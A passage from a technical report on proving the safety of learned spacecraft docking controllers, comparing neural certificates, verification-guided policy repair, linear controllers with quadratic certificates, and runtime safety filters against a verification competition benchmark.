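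The goal region is also conservative. The team replaces the original docking circle with a square 0.7 metres wide that just fits inside it, because four linear inequalities can describe a square.

These checks cover only the moments when the policy reads the state. Between readings, a deputy near the chief could exceed the speed limit by less than 0.001 m/s (a calculated figure). An engineer could prevent this by lowering the encoded limit by that amount.

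### What the certificate study proved

The team first trained networks of seven sizes without certificates and simulated each on 4,000 random approaches, starting from rest within 10 metres of the chief on each axis. Every network with at least 8 neurons per layer docked in 99% or more of the runs, but safety varied erratically with size. The network with 64 neurons in each of two layers stayed within the speed limit in every run, while the one with 32 did so in only 5% and the one with 200 in 92%. The smallest, with 4 neurons per layer, was always safe but docked in only 10% of the runs. Adding neurons didn't reliably make a policy safer, so safety had to come from the certificate rather than from ordinary training.

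For the proofs, the deputy starts at rest anywhere in a square centred on the chief. It has to obey the speed limit and stay within one metre of the square's edges. The team ran the training loop five times for each method and starting square. The table gives the number of successful runs for some of the squares, and the fastest total time for the chained certificates.

| Starting positions, each axis | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Chain of filtered certificates |
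|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Within 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Within 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2 stages, 2.4 hours) |
| Within 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2 stages, 1.8 hours) |
| Within 7 m | – | – | 5 of 5 (3 stages, 2.5 hours) |
| Within 9 m | – | – | 5 of 5 (4 stages, 3.6 hours) |
| Within 11 m | – | – | 5 of 5 (5 stages, 5.7 hours) |

Filtering made single certificates practical up to about 3 metres, and chaining extended the range to 11 metres. A legal approach from the far corners of the largest square takes at least 70 seconds by simple arithmetic, so the proof covers flights longer than the 40 seconds used in the competition.

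The times for the chains are somewhat optimistic, because each stage builds on the fastest of the five runs for the stage before, and the success rates refer only to the last stage. Run times also vary considerably by chance. In a separate set of trials that extended a 2-metre certificate to 4 metres, two runs from the same first stage took 1.6 and 5.8 hours. These runs also used roughly ten hours of processor time for every hour elapsed. This much computation is acceptable for a proof that engineers need only once per policy.

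Three set-based methods did not work on the docking problem. In the induction study, Mandal and colleagues tried one that builds a chain of sets forwards from the starting states, but they couldn't find a chain that ended inside the goal region. Another worked backwards from the goal, but they struggled to compute large enough sets. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* has since applied the backward approach to spacecraft docking, using a neural network to represent the sets.

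The third method divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to the second. If no path through the cells formed a loop or left the grid, every deputy would have to dock. The team found loops however finely they divided the cells, and every cell had a path out of the grid. A path can enter a cell at one state and leave it from another, so it may not match any real flight. In one example, the deputy flew towards the chief for three steps, then entered a cell containing another state from which it could move away. Reachability tools lose information in the same way, which makes their computed sets grow.

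### Faster checks since 2024

Much of the later research tries to make certificates easier to check, because the verifier limits the size of the networks. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note that exact solvers scale poorly with network size. They divide the state space into small regions. In each region, they bound the certificate, its slope and the system's motion above and below with linear functions. If these bounds satisfy the safety condition, so does the certificate, and the method refines only the regions where the bounds are too loose. It handles a broad range of nonlinear activation functions, which removes one reason for replacing tanh with ReLU. Their condition requires that some available command keeps the system safe but, unlike the docking study's, doesn't require a particular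 policy to give that command.

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) remove the separate checking stage by computing the loss over whole sets of states instead of sampled points. A loss of zero therefore proves safety, whereas in the docking study it meant only that the networks were ready to be checked with Marabou. Barrier certificates cover only safety, so the method would need a further condition to prove that the spacecraft docks.

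Counterexamples remain useful for harder properties. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses them to train a controller together with a certificate that covers disturbances and model uncertainty. The paper checks the result with α,β-CROWN and reports certified regions up to 78 times larger than those from a more traditional method. Neither docking study includes disturbances, a weakness this kind of certificate would address.

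Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, return to verifying a fixed number of steps. They join the steps into one graph of the network and the system's motion, so the verifier can track how later states depend on earlier ones, and they split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Their definition of safety includes reaching a goal within the time limit, so this kind of tool could prove docking by a deadline. Proving this from the competition's starting states would require a graph of at least 340 steps.

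Two other papers from 2026 deal with docking directly but prove different things. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the competition's equations of motion with a new controller that adds a small neural correction to a conventional linear one. It proves a bound of 1.23 on a measure of how strongly the closed loop can amplify differences in its inputs, compared with 1.79 from a simpler method. This is a robustness result and doesn't prove that the deputy docks.

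*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a linear docking controller instead of a neural one. Before flight, a language model proposes numbers for the controller and its quadratic certificate, a verifier checks them, and the search keeps the designs with the best guarantees. One of the search's objectives is the guaranteed docking time, which the neural certificate barely limits. The motion in the planar task is already linear, so a neural policy may not offer enough to justify the harder proof.

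Some researchers have also moved part of the proof into flight, as in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025).

### How these proofs compare with the benchmark

The certificate study proves more than the competition asks for, but about a much easier policy and starting region.

| | Competition benchmark | Induction study | Certificate study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two of 256 tanh neurons | Two of 20 ReLU neurons | Two of 20 ReLU neurons per policy |
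| Starting positions, each axis | 70 to 106 m | Within 25 m | Within 11 m |
| Starting velocities, each axis | Within 0.28 m/s | Within 0.2 m/s | Zero |
| Property | Obeys the speed limit | Eventually moves closer | Docks and obeys the speed limit |
| Time covered | 40 s | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Moments covered | All | Readings only | Readings only |
| Policy | Fixed in advance | Retrained to ease the proof | Trained with the certificate |
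| Result | Unproved | Proved | Proved |

The last difference in the set-up, whether the policy is fixed, may matter as much as the size of the network. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the certificate team can change the policy as well as the certificate. A competition tool has to analyse the network as given, including any irregular behaviour left by training.

A certificate for the competition's policy would avoid accumulating errors over 40 steps. But each check would involve 512 tanh neurons in the policy alone, and tanh can't be represented exactly by straight-line pieces. The certificate would also have to separate the fastest starting states from states that break the speed limit, and the gap between them is only 0.007 m/s. If the policy breaks the limit from some starting state, no certificate exists.

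Alternatively, the chain of small policies could be extended outwards until it covered the competition's starting positions. The last four stages of the longest chain each added two metres, and the fastest run for each took 0.8, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.1 hours. Extending the chain from 11 to 106 metres at the same spacing would take 48 more stages, or a little over four days at 2.1 hours each. It would probably take longer, because the times were rising, and the new stages would also have to cover deputies that start out moving. This would prove docking for 53 small networks flown in sequence, but not for the competition's own network.

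## Changing the policy so that it can be proved

Mandal and colleagues could train their small ReLU networks to suit the verifier, while a competition tool has to verify the docking policy unchanged. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from the policy. If so, engineers could train it differently, repair it or replace it instead of waiting for better tools.

The competition's navigation task allows a controlled comparison. A small robot has to avoid an obstacle and be inside a goal region after six seconds. The task comes with two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One learned from individual states by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other from small sets of states. The property and the initial set are the same for both. The table gives the 2026 results from Sasaki and colleagues.

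| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | No result | 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the other, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. The tools enclose networks in different ways, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on one tool's method. But the comparison involves only one network of each kind, and networks trained in the same way can differ a lot. The competition has only one docking controller, so it doesn't allow the same comparison for docking.

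### Training on sets of states

Ordinary training works out how a small change in each weight would affect the score at a sampled state, then adjusts the weights accordingly. Set-based training does the same for a small set around the state. This is possible because the bounds that a reachability tool computes are themselves formulas in the weights. If the inputs to a layer lie within $w_j$ of their central values, interval bounds put output i within

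$$\rho_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,w_j$$

of its central value. The slope of this radius with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $w_j$ times the sign of the weight. The chain rule carries such slopes back through the layers, as it does for ordinary outputs. In its simplest form, the training loss is the usual loss plus a multiple of the output's radius.

The extra term favours networks that are easy to bound. The two-neuron network used earlier, tanh(0.5v) − tanh(0.4v), has a true output range of ±0.082 but an interval bound of ±0.842. A single neuron that computes tanh(0.0824v) gives nearly the same output, within 0.01 for every v between −1 and 1, and its interval bound is exact. The two networks therefore have similar losses in ordinary training, but when the loss includes the radius, the two-neuron network's penalty is ten times as large.

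The same term also makes policies that respond gently easier to prove safe. In the invented single-axis example, the policy brakes with a thrust of −3v newtons, and if a tool ignores the link between velocity and thrust, the velocity range it computes grows by 25% a second. Braking with −0.3v newtons would reduce the growth to 2.5% a second. After 40 seconds, the range would be 2.7 times its starting width, so a tool could offset the growth by cutting each velocity range into three pieces instead of 7,500 (arithmetic). This fits the navigation results, where CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes instead of 640.

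A gentler policy reacts more slowly. The −0.3v policy takes about 27 seconds to halve the deputy's velocity, compared with 2.4 seconds for the −3v policy. This may not matter much for the benchmark's speed limit, because at the top starting velocity the gentle policy still brakes at least seven times as hard as the tightest start requires. It could matter more after a thruster fault. Sasaki and colleagues don't report whether the set-trained robot drives worse than the other.

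### Repairing the policy after a failed proof

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, which starts with a policy that has failed verification and uses the failure to decide what to change. The team tested it on cruise control, a car version of the navigation task, and planar docking.

ReachECO needs an unusual kind of policy. For docking, the policy compares each of the four state numbers with 161 thresholds and passes the results through two layers of 1,024 lookup tables, each of which turns six bits into one. Such a policy can still learn by gradient descent, and the team trained three with proximal policy optimisation, which was also used for the original docking policy. The thresholds divide the state space into about 690 million cells (162⁴), and the policy applies the same thrust to every state within a cell.

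This removes the main source of error described earlier, because every pairing of a state with a thrust within a cell is correct. The verifier splits each set of states along the cell boundaries, looks up the exact thrust for each piece and applies the equations of motion, so it never has to approximate the network. Some error remains because the verifier encloses every result in a box and merges boxes that fall in the same cell.

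Verification runs forwards one second at a time until some box could break the speed limit in the next second. ReachECO then looks for a different thrust for that box. If none works, it goes back a second and looks for a safe sequence of two thrusts, then three, and so on. Two repairs may need different thrusts in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for an assignment that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy. Verification then resumes, and the policy is certified only after a complete pass with no further repairs. The team proved that, under stated assumptions, the procedure always stops with either a certified policy or "unknown". The retraining loop in the certificate study has no such guarantee.

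Repair also changes the policy less than retraining does. In the cruise-control experiments, retraining lookup-table policies on their failures until they passed verification changed the output in about 97% of states, compared with about 8% for repair with ReachECO.

### What the repair study proved about docking

The docking proof covers starting positions from 70 to 120 metres on each axis and velocities within 0.28 m/s. This range includes the competition's entire initial set and has almost twice its volume. The deputy must obey the speed limit, including between readings, until it enters a square 0.7 metres wide around the chief.

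The proof formally guarantees safety, not liveness. However, the team reports that the computed sets took more than 850 steps to converge to the docking square. If none of the sets remained outside the square, every deputy docks, and the slowest takes a little over 14 minutes. By calculation, the fastest permitted approach from the farthest corner takes about eight minutes.

| Policy | Safe runs from a 130 m circle | Safe runs from the initial set | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
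|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's tanh network | 95.2% | 100% | – | Not proved |
| Lookup tables, first | 100% | 100% | 5 | 15 min |
| Lookup tables, second | 95.6% | 100% | 0 | 23 min |
| Lookup tables, third | 96.0% | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 min |

The percentages describe the policies before repair. The first lookup-table policy was safe in every simulation, but the verifier could certify it only after five cells were changed. Those cells may contain rare faults that the simulations missed, or the boxes around them may have been too loose. The second needed no changes, although it was unsafe in 4.4% of runs from elsewhere on the circle. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of runs from the initial set, but repairing it changed less than 0.001% of its cells, mostly near the chief.

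The competition's own policy also had unsafe runs, 4.8% of the 1,000 that started on the circle. All its runs from the initial set were safe, so the benchmark's question remains open.

ReachECO replaced the policy's thrust with alternatives that included commands from a simple backup controller, which heads for the chief at 0.15 m/s, below the speed limit everywhere. The repairs were mostly simple, and ReachECO had to go back an extra second in only 21 cases. This is consistent with Dunlap and colleagues' argument that a deputy at the speed limit always has a safe command available.

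These results help explain why the competition's benchmark is still unsolved. The repair study uses the same equations of motion, nonlinear speed rule and smallest margin of 0.007 m/s, and it follows the deputy for more than twenty times as long. None of these features is therefore enough to rule out a proof. The main differences are the policy and the verifier's use of many small boxes, which the policy's cells make practical.

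The thin margin still requires care between readings. The team divides each second into ten segments and encloses the motion in each one. If K is the six-by-six matrix for the motion and z is the state with the two thrusts added, then over a segment of half-length δ the state differs from its midpoint value by at most

$$\left(e^{|K|\delta} - I\right)|z|$$

where the bars replace each entry by its absolute value. With ten segments and full thrust, this adds about 0.004 m/s to each side of the velocity range, more than half the margin. The verifier therefore repeats any failed check with a hundred segments, which reduces the addition to about 0.0004 m/s (arithmetic).

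Switching to lookup tables reduces performance only slightly on this task. The three certified policies earned average rewards of 2.99 to 3.07 in simulation, compared with 3.10 for the competition's network. More complex spacecraft are likely to pose a bigger problem. With the same thresholds, docking in three dimensions would have about 18 trillion cells by simple calculation. The verifier needs to examine only the cells the deputy might enter, but their number would also rise steeply. The team tested only systems with two to four state variables and names higher dimensions as its most important remaining challenge.

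### A linear controller with a neural correction

Another option is to let a conventional controller do most of the work. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* takes the benchmark's equations and commands the thrust

$$u = K s + w(s)$$

where s is the state, K is a fixed matrix and w is a neural network. The matrix comes from a standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator, which balances deviations from the target against thrust. The network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons, like the competition's, but a tanh output limits its contribution to 1 newton per axis. It learned from examples of the desired correction, without reinforcement learning.

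The study's bound on disturbances compares two flights in which different unwanted forces, d and d′, act on the deputy. It has the form

$$\sum_k \|s_k - s'_k\|^2 \;\le\; \gamma \sum_k \|d_k - d'_k\|^2 + \chi(s_0, s'_0)$$

where χ depends only on the starting states and is zero when they are the same. The reported figure is √γ, and a smaller value means less amplification. It holds even if each thruster delivers up to 5% more or less than commanded.

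Methods that analyse all the neurons together give the tightest value, 1.15. The paper's new method gives 1.23 to 1.48, and an older one that reduces the network to a single number gives 1.79 to 2.10. The new method is mainly intended for networks too deep for the full analysis, and the docking network isn't that deep.

None of these figures proves that the deputy obeys the speed limit. The bound compares two flights and adds up their differences over time, so the deputy could be moving much too fast in both flights while the difference between them stays small.

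The bound implies that this controller would break the speed limit from the benchmark's starting positions. Suppose an undisturbed deputy settles at the chief, and a steady outside force holds another deputy still at the nearest corner, 99 metres away. A steady force can displace the deputy by at most 1.15 metres per newton, so this force must be at least 86 newtons. Since the deputy is still, the controller must be pushing back almost equally hard. Without the outside force, the same command would give a 12 kg deputy a speed of about 7 m/s within one second, while the limit is about 0.4 m/s.

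The benchmark's two thrusters can produce only about 1.4 newtons together, so its spacecraft couldn't carry out such a command. The case study sets no limit on total thrust, although the general method can represent thrust limits as a form of uncertainty. The result therefore describes robustness for a more powerful spacecraft, or for one already very close to the chief.

### No network in flight

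The linear docking controllers in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* need no neural network on the spacecraft. An exact calculation with fractions checks each proposed controller and its quadratic certificate, $V(z) = z^\top P z$, in milliseconds. The controller must be stable, obey the speed limit and dock within a guaranteed number of steps. Lean, a separate program, also checks a formal proof for the best controller from each search method.

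A quadratic certificate can give a useful deadline because a stable linear system can shrink V by at least a fixed factor q at every step. The deputy must then reach its goal within

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(V_{\text{start}}/V_{\text{goal}})}{\ln(1/q)} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the single-axis example, V = v² shrinks by a factor of 0.75² each second. Slowing from 0.28 to 0.01 m/s then takes at most 12 steps, compared with the 112 that the earlier fixed-decrease certificate guaranteed.

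The team compared language models with classical methods for generating proposals, with the goal of minimising the guaranteed docking time. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, beat the standard classical baselines in every run. But when a classical optimiser chose its certificates to reduce that guaranteed time, the team detected no difference between it and either model on docking. Much of the models' apparent advantage therefore came from how the baselines chose their certificates.

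A control experiment gives stronger evidence for designing the policy and the proof together. Searches that kept certified candidates found new certified designs in every run, while searches without that rule found none. The team then tried to certify the 9,399 controllers from the unrestricted search and succeeded with only two. A different kind of certificate might have covered more of them, but good performance alone didn't make a controller easy to certify.

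These designs also have guarantees that the neural docking proofs lack. Some have proofs that allow for bounded measurement noise and rounding error. For all but one of the search methods, the best docking design has a proof that V keeps decreasing when the thrusters reach their limits.

However, a linear law is less flexible. A law that makes the deputy's speed proportional to its distance from the chief can allow at most about 0.0032 m/s per metre, because a higher rate would break the speed limit at 170 metres, the farthest start in the repair study. The deputy would then need about 32 minutes to come within 0.35 metres of the chief (calculated here), more than twice as long as the slowest flight in the lookup-table proofs. A nonlinear policy can stay closer to the speed limit near the chief, where a proportional law becomes very slow. This may justify a learned policy if docking time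 matters.

### Which results still concern a learned policy

The lookup-table result is the clearest proof of a reinforcement-learned docking policy over the competition's full initial set. The second policy is the best example, because it came from ordinary training and passed verification unchanged. The team chose the policy's form with verification in mind, but that choice didn't determine how the policy would fly the spacecraft.

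The repaired policies' behaviour still comes almost entirely from training, but the proof depends on commands that training didn't produce. This makes no difference to an engineer who needs a safe spacecraft, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether reinforcement learning produced a safe policy. For the third policy it clearly didn't, since that policy was often unsafe before the repair.

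Neither the linear controller with a neural correction nor the explicit law is a reinforcement-learned policy, so they are more relevant to whether docking needs reinforcement learning at all. For the planar task, the case for reinforcement learning is weak unless speed matters. It could be stronger for spacecraft that also have to turn, avoid obstacles or work with fewer thrusters, but a linear law and a quadratic certificate may not be enough for those tasks.

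Set-based training would change the competition's policy least, because the network could keep its size and its tanh neurons. The organisers could add a second docking controller with the same architecture but trained on sets, as they did for navigation. If the tools could prove the new controller safe, then the original's training would be largely what made it hard to prove safe. A failed proof would be harder to interpret, since the set-based training might not have gone far enough.

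## What a runtime filter guarantees on the same docking task

Retraining, repair and lookup tables change the policy so that a tool can prove it safe. A runtime filter leaves the policy unchanged, so it could work with the competition's own docking network.

Dunlap and colleagues sorted docking filters into four designs, based on how a filter intervenes and how it detects danger. A filter can intervene by switching to a backup controller or by computing the permitted command closest to the original. It can detect danger explicitly, from a formula for the safe states, or implicitly, by simulating what the backup controller would do next.

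### Switching to a backup controller

A switching filter, or simplex filter, predicts the state one second ahead under the policy's command. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup controller supplies the thrust. Hamilton and colleagues write this rule in a form equivalent to

$$u = \begin{cases} u_\pi & \text{if } s' \in S \\ u_b(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

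where $u_\pi$ is the policy's command, s′ is the predicted state, S is the safe set and $u_b$ is the backup controller.

In the explicit version, S is a formula, such as "the speed is at or below the limit". In the implicit version, the filter simulates the backup controller from s′ onwards and accepts the policy's command only if the whole simulated flight obeys the rule. Engineers then don't have to derive a formula for S, but the filter has to run a simulation at every reading. For a pendulum task in the same study, the filter simulated up to 100 steps.

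A simulation of 100 steps doesn't prove that step 101 is safe, so an implicit filter can guarantee safety for all time only if the backup brings the deputy somewhere it can stay safely indefinitely. The parking orbits around the chief are suitable because the deputy's speed on them is always at least 0.2 m/s below the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) includes a switch that moves the deputy to a backup orbit and stays on once triggered.

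### Finding the closest permitted command

An optimising filter usually makes smaller changes. Let h be the margin between the deputy's speed and the speed limit:

$$h = 0.2 + 2nr - v$$

The deputy obeys the rule as long as h is not negative. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\dot{h} + \gamma h \ge 0$$

This is the barrier condition, and h is a control barrier function. The designer chooses the gain γ, which must be positive. The deputy may reduce a large margin quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as h does. If the condition holds at every instant, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative.

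The equations of motion turn this into a condition on the thrust:

$$2n\,\frac{x\dot{x}+y\dot{y}}{r} \;-\; \frac{3n^2x\dot{x}}{v} \;-\; \frac{\dot{x}F_x+\dot{y}F_y}{mv} \;+\; \gamma h \;\ge\; 0$$

The four terms are the change in the limit as the deputy moves, the effect of drift on its speed, the effect of thrust, and the allowance set by the gain. The Coriolis terms cancel because they don't affect the speed. Once the filter has read the state, F_x and F_y are the only unknowns, and the condition is linear in them.

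The filter then solves

$$\min_{F_x,\,F_y}\; (F_x-F_x^\pi)^2 + (F_y-F_y^\pi)^2$$

subject to the barrier condition and the thrust limits of ±1 newton, where $F_x^\pi$ and $F_y^\pi$ are the policy's commands. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program. On a chart of F_x against F_y, the barrier condition is a straight line with the permitted thrusts on one side. If the policy's command is on the wrong side, the filter moves it to the nearest permitted point. With only one barrier condition, this takes a few dozen arithmetic operations, compared with about 68,000 multiplications to evaluate the network once.

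### The filter at the tightest corner

The benchmark's hardest starting state has the deputy at x = y = 70 metres, moving inward at 0.28 m/s on each axis. The margin h there is 0.0074 m/s. With an illustrative gain of 0.1 per second, the barrier condition becomes

$$-0.00081 + 0.00016 + 0.0589\,(F_x+F_y) + 0.00074 \ge 0$$

The two thrust components must therefore sum to at least −0.0013 newtons (calculated). Coasting barely meets this condition, so almost any net inward push violates it. The table compares the two designs for four commands at this state.

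| Policy's command (F_x, F_y) | Switching filter | Optimising filter |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), full thrust inwards | Backup takes over | (−0.0007, −0.0007) |
| (−0.5, 0.2), partly inwards | Backup takes over | (−0.35, 0.35) |
| (0, 0), coasting | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| (0.1, 0.1), braking | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the second row, the optimising filter removes the inward part of the push and keeps the sideways part, whereas the switching filter discards the whole command.

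The filters also intervene at different times. If the policy kept coasting, the switching filter would intervene after about eleven seconds, when its next prediction exceeded the limit. The optimising filter would begin braking at the second or third reading, with a calculated combined thrust of about a thousandth of a newton.

The gain determines how cautious the optimising filter is. At 0.05 per second, the filter would require a small braking thrust straight away, and at 1 per second it would permit a combined inward push of 0.11 newtons. A lower gain makes the deputy approach the limit more slowly, but the filter interferes with the policy more often.

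### What has to be proved

A filter can replace a dangerous command only if a safe one exists. Its proof must therefore show that, from every state in the safe set, some available thrust keeps the deputy in that set. Hamilton and colleagues' definition requires only that the next state obey the rule. This is too weak in general, because a state can obey the rule and still make a later violation unavoidable, as with the car heading for the wall.

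For the speed limit alone, the safe set can include every legal state. Consider a deputy exactly at the limit. If it flies straight towards the chief, the limit falls at a rate of 2nv, and in any direction drift can raise its speed by at most 3n²r per second. Since v equals 0.2 + 2nr at the limit, the deputy needs a deceleration of at most

$$2nv + 3n^2r = 0.4n + 7n^2r$$

At 150 metres, the bound is about 0.0015 m/s². The deputy's thrusters can oppose motion in any direction with at least 1 newton, which gives 0.083 m/s². The bound reaches that figure only when the deputy is about 11 kilometres from the chief (arithmetic).

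At the benchmark's tightest corner, the requirement is only 0.00066 m/s², because drift helps to slow the deputy.

At this point, Dunlap and colleagues' published proof mistakenly compares an acceleration with a thrust in newtons, without dividing the thrust by the deputy's mass. For a 12 kg deputy, this overstates the available braking twelvefold. By calculation, their conclusion still holds if the speed along each axis also stays below 10 m/s, a cap that Hamilton and colleagues list for their docking tasks. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* includes the mass in the condition.

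This argument doesn't involve the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. The guarantee applies to every legal starting state and has no time limit, because each reading begins from a state in the safe set.

### Commands that last a full second

The barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but the benchmark's policy changes its thrust only once a second. A filter that checks the condition only at each reading can therefore let the deputy break the limit between readings.

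A high gain can cause this. At the corner, a gain of 2 per second permits an inward push that uses up the whole margin in about half a second. Lowering the gain to 1 or less prevents this for pushes straight inwards.

Sideways thrust remains a problem at any gain. Suppose the policy commands 1 newton along x and −1 newton along y at the corner. The components sum to zero, so the command passes the test with a gain of 0.1. At that instant, the thrust is perpendicular to the velocity and doesn't change the speed. But the thrust soon adds sideways velocity to the deputy's inward velocity, so the speed rises. It exceeds the limit after about 0.6 seconds and is 0.01 m/s over by the next reading (by calculation).

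A discrete version of the condition prevents this. The filter computes the next state s′ from the exact one-second formula and requires

$$h(s') \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s)$$

with γ now a fraction between 0 and 1. Speed is nearly always highest at one end of the second, because the velocity changes almost linearly while the thrust is constant. At the benchmark's starting distances, checking the two ends therefore leaves an error of less than 0.0001 m/s. With γ at 0.1, the filter changes the sideways command from (1, −1) to about (1, −0.77).

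The condition now requires the next velocity to lie inside a circle, so it is no longer linear in the thrust and the optimisation is slightly harder. A filter could keep the quadratic program by using a polygon inside the circle, as in the 32-condition version of the speed limit.

The safety proof still holds after the change because a deputy at the speed limit can brake for a full second and slow by up to 0.08 m/s, while the limit falls by only about 0.001 m/s in that time.

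### What the docking experiments found

Dunlap and colleagues tested all four designs on docking in three dimensions. The deputy started 9.85 kilometres from the chief, and its speed limit rose with distance at a rate of 4n, twice the benchmark's. The primary controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, so the test involved no neural network. The team aimed to show that each design was feasible and to compare computing times, which they reported only relative to one another. They did not report violation counts or docking rates.

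Hamilton and colleagues provide better evidence about learned policies. They used the benchmark's slope of 2n and ran the same four designs. The table shows their planar results for policies trained with proximal policy optimisation and no filter. Each row covers ten networks with 100 runs each, and the last two columns are averages per run.

| Filter | Speeding penalty in training | Docked, filter off | Docked, filter on | Speeding steps, filter off | Interventions, filter on |
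|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | No | 47% | 60% | 132 | 269 |
| Explicit optimising | No | 37% | 61% | 126 | 320 |
| Implicit switching | No | 27% | 73% | 144 | 191 |
| Implicit optimising | No | 20% | 49% | 144 | 337 |
| Explicit switching | Yes | 68% | 67% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Explicit optimising | Yes | 69% | 68% | 1.2 | 135 |
| Implicit switching | Yes | 93% | 91% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Implicit optimising | Yes | 76% | 78% | 1.0 | 138 |

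Comparisons between rows are unreliable because the docking rates differ a lot even with every filter off. Within each row, the filters helped the policies that had learned to fly too fast, because slowing a fast deputy lets it dock in some cases where it would have crashed.

For the policies trained with a speeding penalty, the filters changed the docking rate by less than three percentage points. The switching filters intervened about once per run, roughly as often as those policies would have broken the rule. The optimising filters intervened more than 130 times, because the barrier condition also restricts how quickly a deputy may approach the limit.

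The results don't show that the filters prevented every violation. The study counts violations only with the filter off, but its average rewards suggest that some speeding continued with the filter on. For the policies trained without a speeding penalty, the average reward with the filter on was −25.5 under explicit switching, −19.4 under explicit optimising and −17.7 under implicit optimising. By this report's arithmetic, failing to dock, drifting out of bounds and triggering the filter at every step would together lower the total to only about −3.3. The rest must come from the evaluation's speeding penalty, unless the simulator applied it in some unusual way.

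Each speeding step lowers the reward by at least 0.1, so if the deputies were only slightly over the limit, they were over it for more than 140 steps per run. The optimising filters may have allowed this because they check a continuous-time condition once a second, though the study doesn't discuss it. Under implicit switching, the average reward was +1.7, which is too high for much speeding to have occurred.

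In three dimensions, policies trained with a speeding penalty docked in 80% of runs without a filter but in only 3% with the implicit optimising filter, which intervened at every step. The explicit optimising filter enforced the same speed limit on policies trained in the same way, and they docked in 88% of runs, compared with 89% without it. Docking was therefore possible under the speed limit, and the problem was in the implicit filter's design or code.

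Researchers have also tested learned inspection policies with barrier filters outside simulation. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones in place of spacecraft.

### Errors in navigation, the model and the code

The filter's proof assumes that the filter knows the true state. If the measured velocity can be wrong by up to $e_v$ and the measured position by up to $e_r$, a cautious filter has to work with the smaller margin

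$$h - e_v - 2n\,e_r$$

A position error of one metre reduces the margin by only 0.002 m/s. A velocity error of 0.01 m/s reduces it by 0.01 m/s, which is more than the margin at the benchmark's tightest corner. The cautious filter would then treat that corner as unsafe. The barrier condition requires a negative margin to grow, so the filter would brake at once, but it could no longer guarantee that the deputy had obeyed the limit from the start.

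The filter needs a similar allowance for errors in the model of the motion. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter that keeps a turning spacecraft within a line-of-sight limit despite unknown disturbance torques. Like the offline tools, it uses reachable sets, but only for the spacecraft's motion, so it doesn't have to bound a neural network's outputs. *Safe Multi-agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites other filters that account for disturbances, faults, and commands that change only at intervals.

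A mistake in the filter's code can break the guarantee even when the proof is correct. Hamilton and colleagues give the thrust range as ±1 m/s², but their equations imply ±1 newton. If an engineer copied the printed unit into the optimising filter, it would calculate the required braking as an acceleration and send that number to the thrusters as a force. A 12 kg deputy would then brake at a twelfth of the intended rate.

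By calculation, a coasting deputy at the benchmark's corner would then break the limit only about half a second later than one with no filter. The thrusters could brake much harder, but the filter makes only the smallest correction that its equations allow. Simulation would expose this mistake quickly. A formula that divides by speed would also divide by zero at the start of these training runs, when the deputy is at rest, unless the code handled that case separately.

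The aircraft-equipment company Collins Aerospace asks in its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) whether engineers can make the monitor and the backup easier to verify than the learned component. In its example, several conventional monitors check a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images.

On the docking benchmark, a filter can check the safety rule at run time because the policy receives the exact state and the rule is a single formula. If the deputy's position came from a neural network processing camera images, the filter would need a guaranteed bound on that network's error.

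### More rules, and no promise to dock

Real missions have more rules than a speed limit. A keep-out zone, for example, depends on position, and thrust affects position only through velocity. The first derivative of the margin therefore contains no thrust, and a filter has to use the second:

$$\ddot{h} + k_1\dot{h} + k_0h \ge 0$$

with two gains, k₀ and k₁. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) uses a discrete-time condition of this type to keep a spacecraft away from another whose acceleration it has to estimate. The filter is an optional last layer there. The main safety guarantees come from a planner that looks several steps ahead, whereas the filter considers only the next command.

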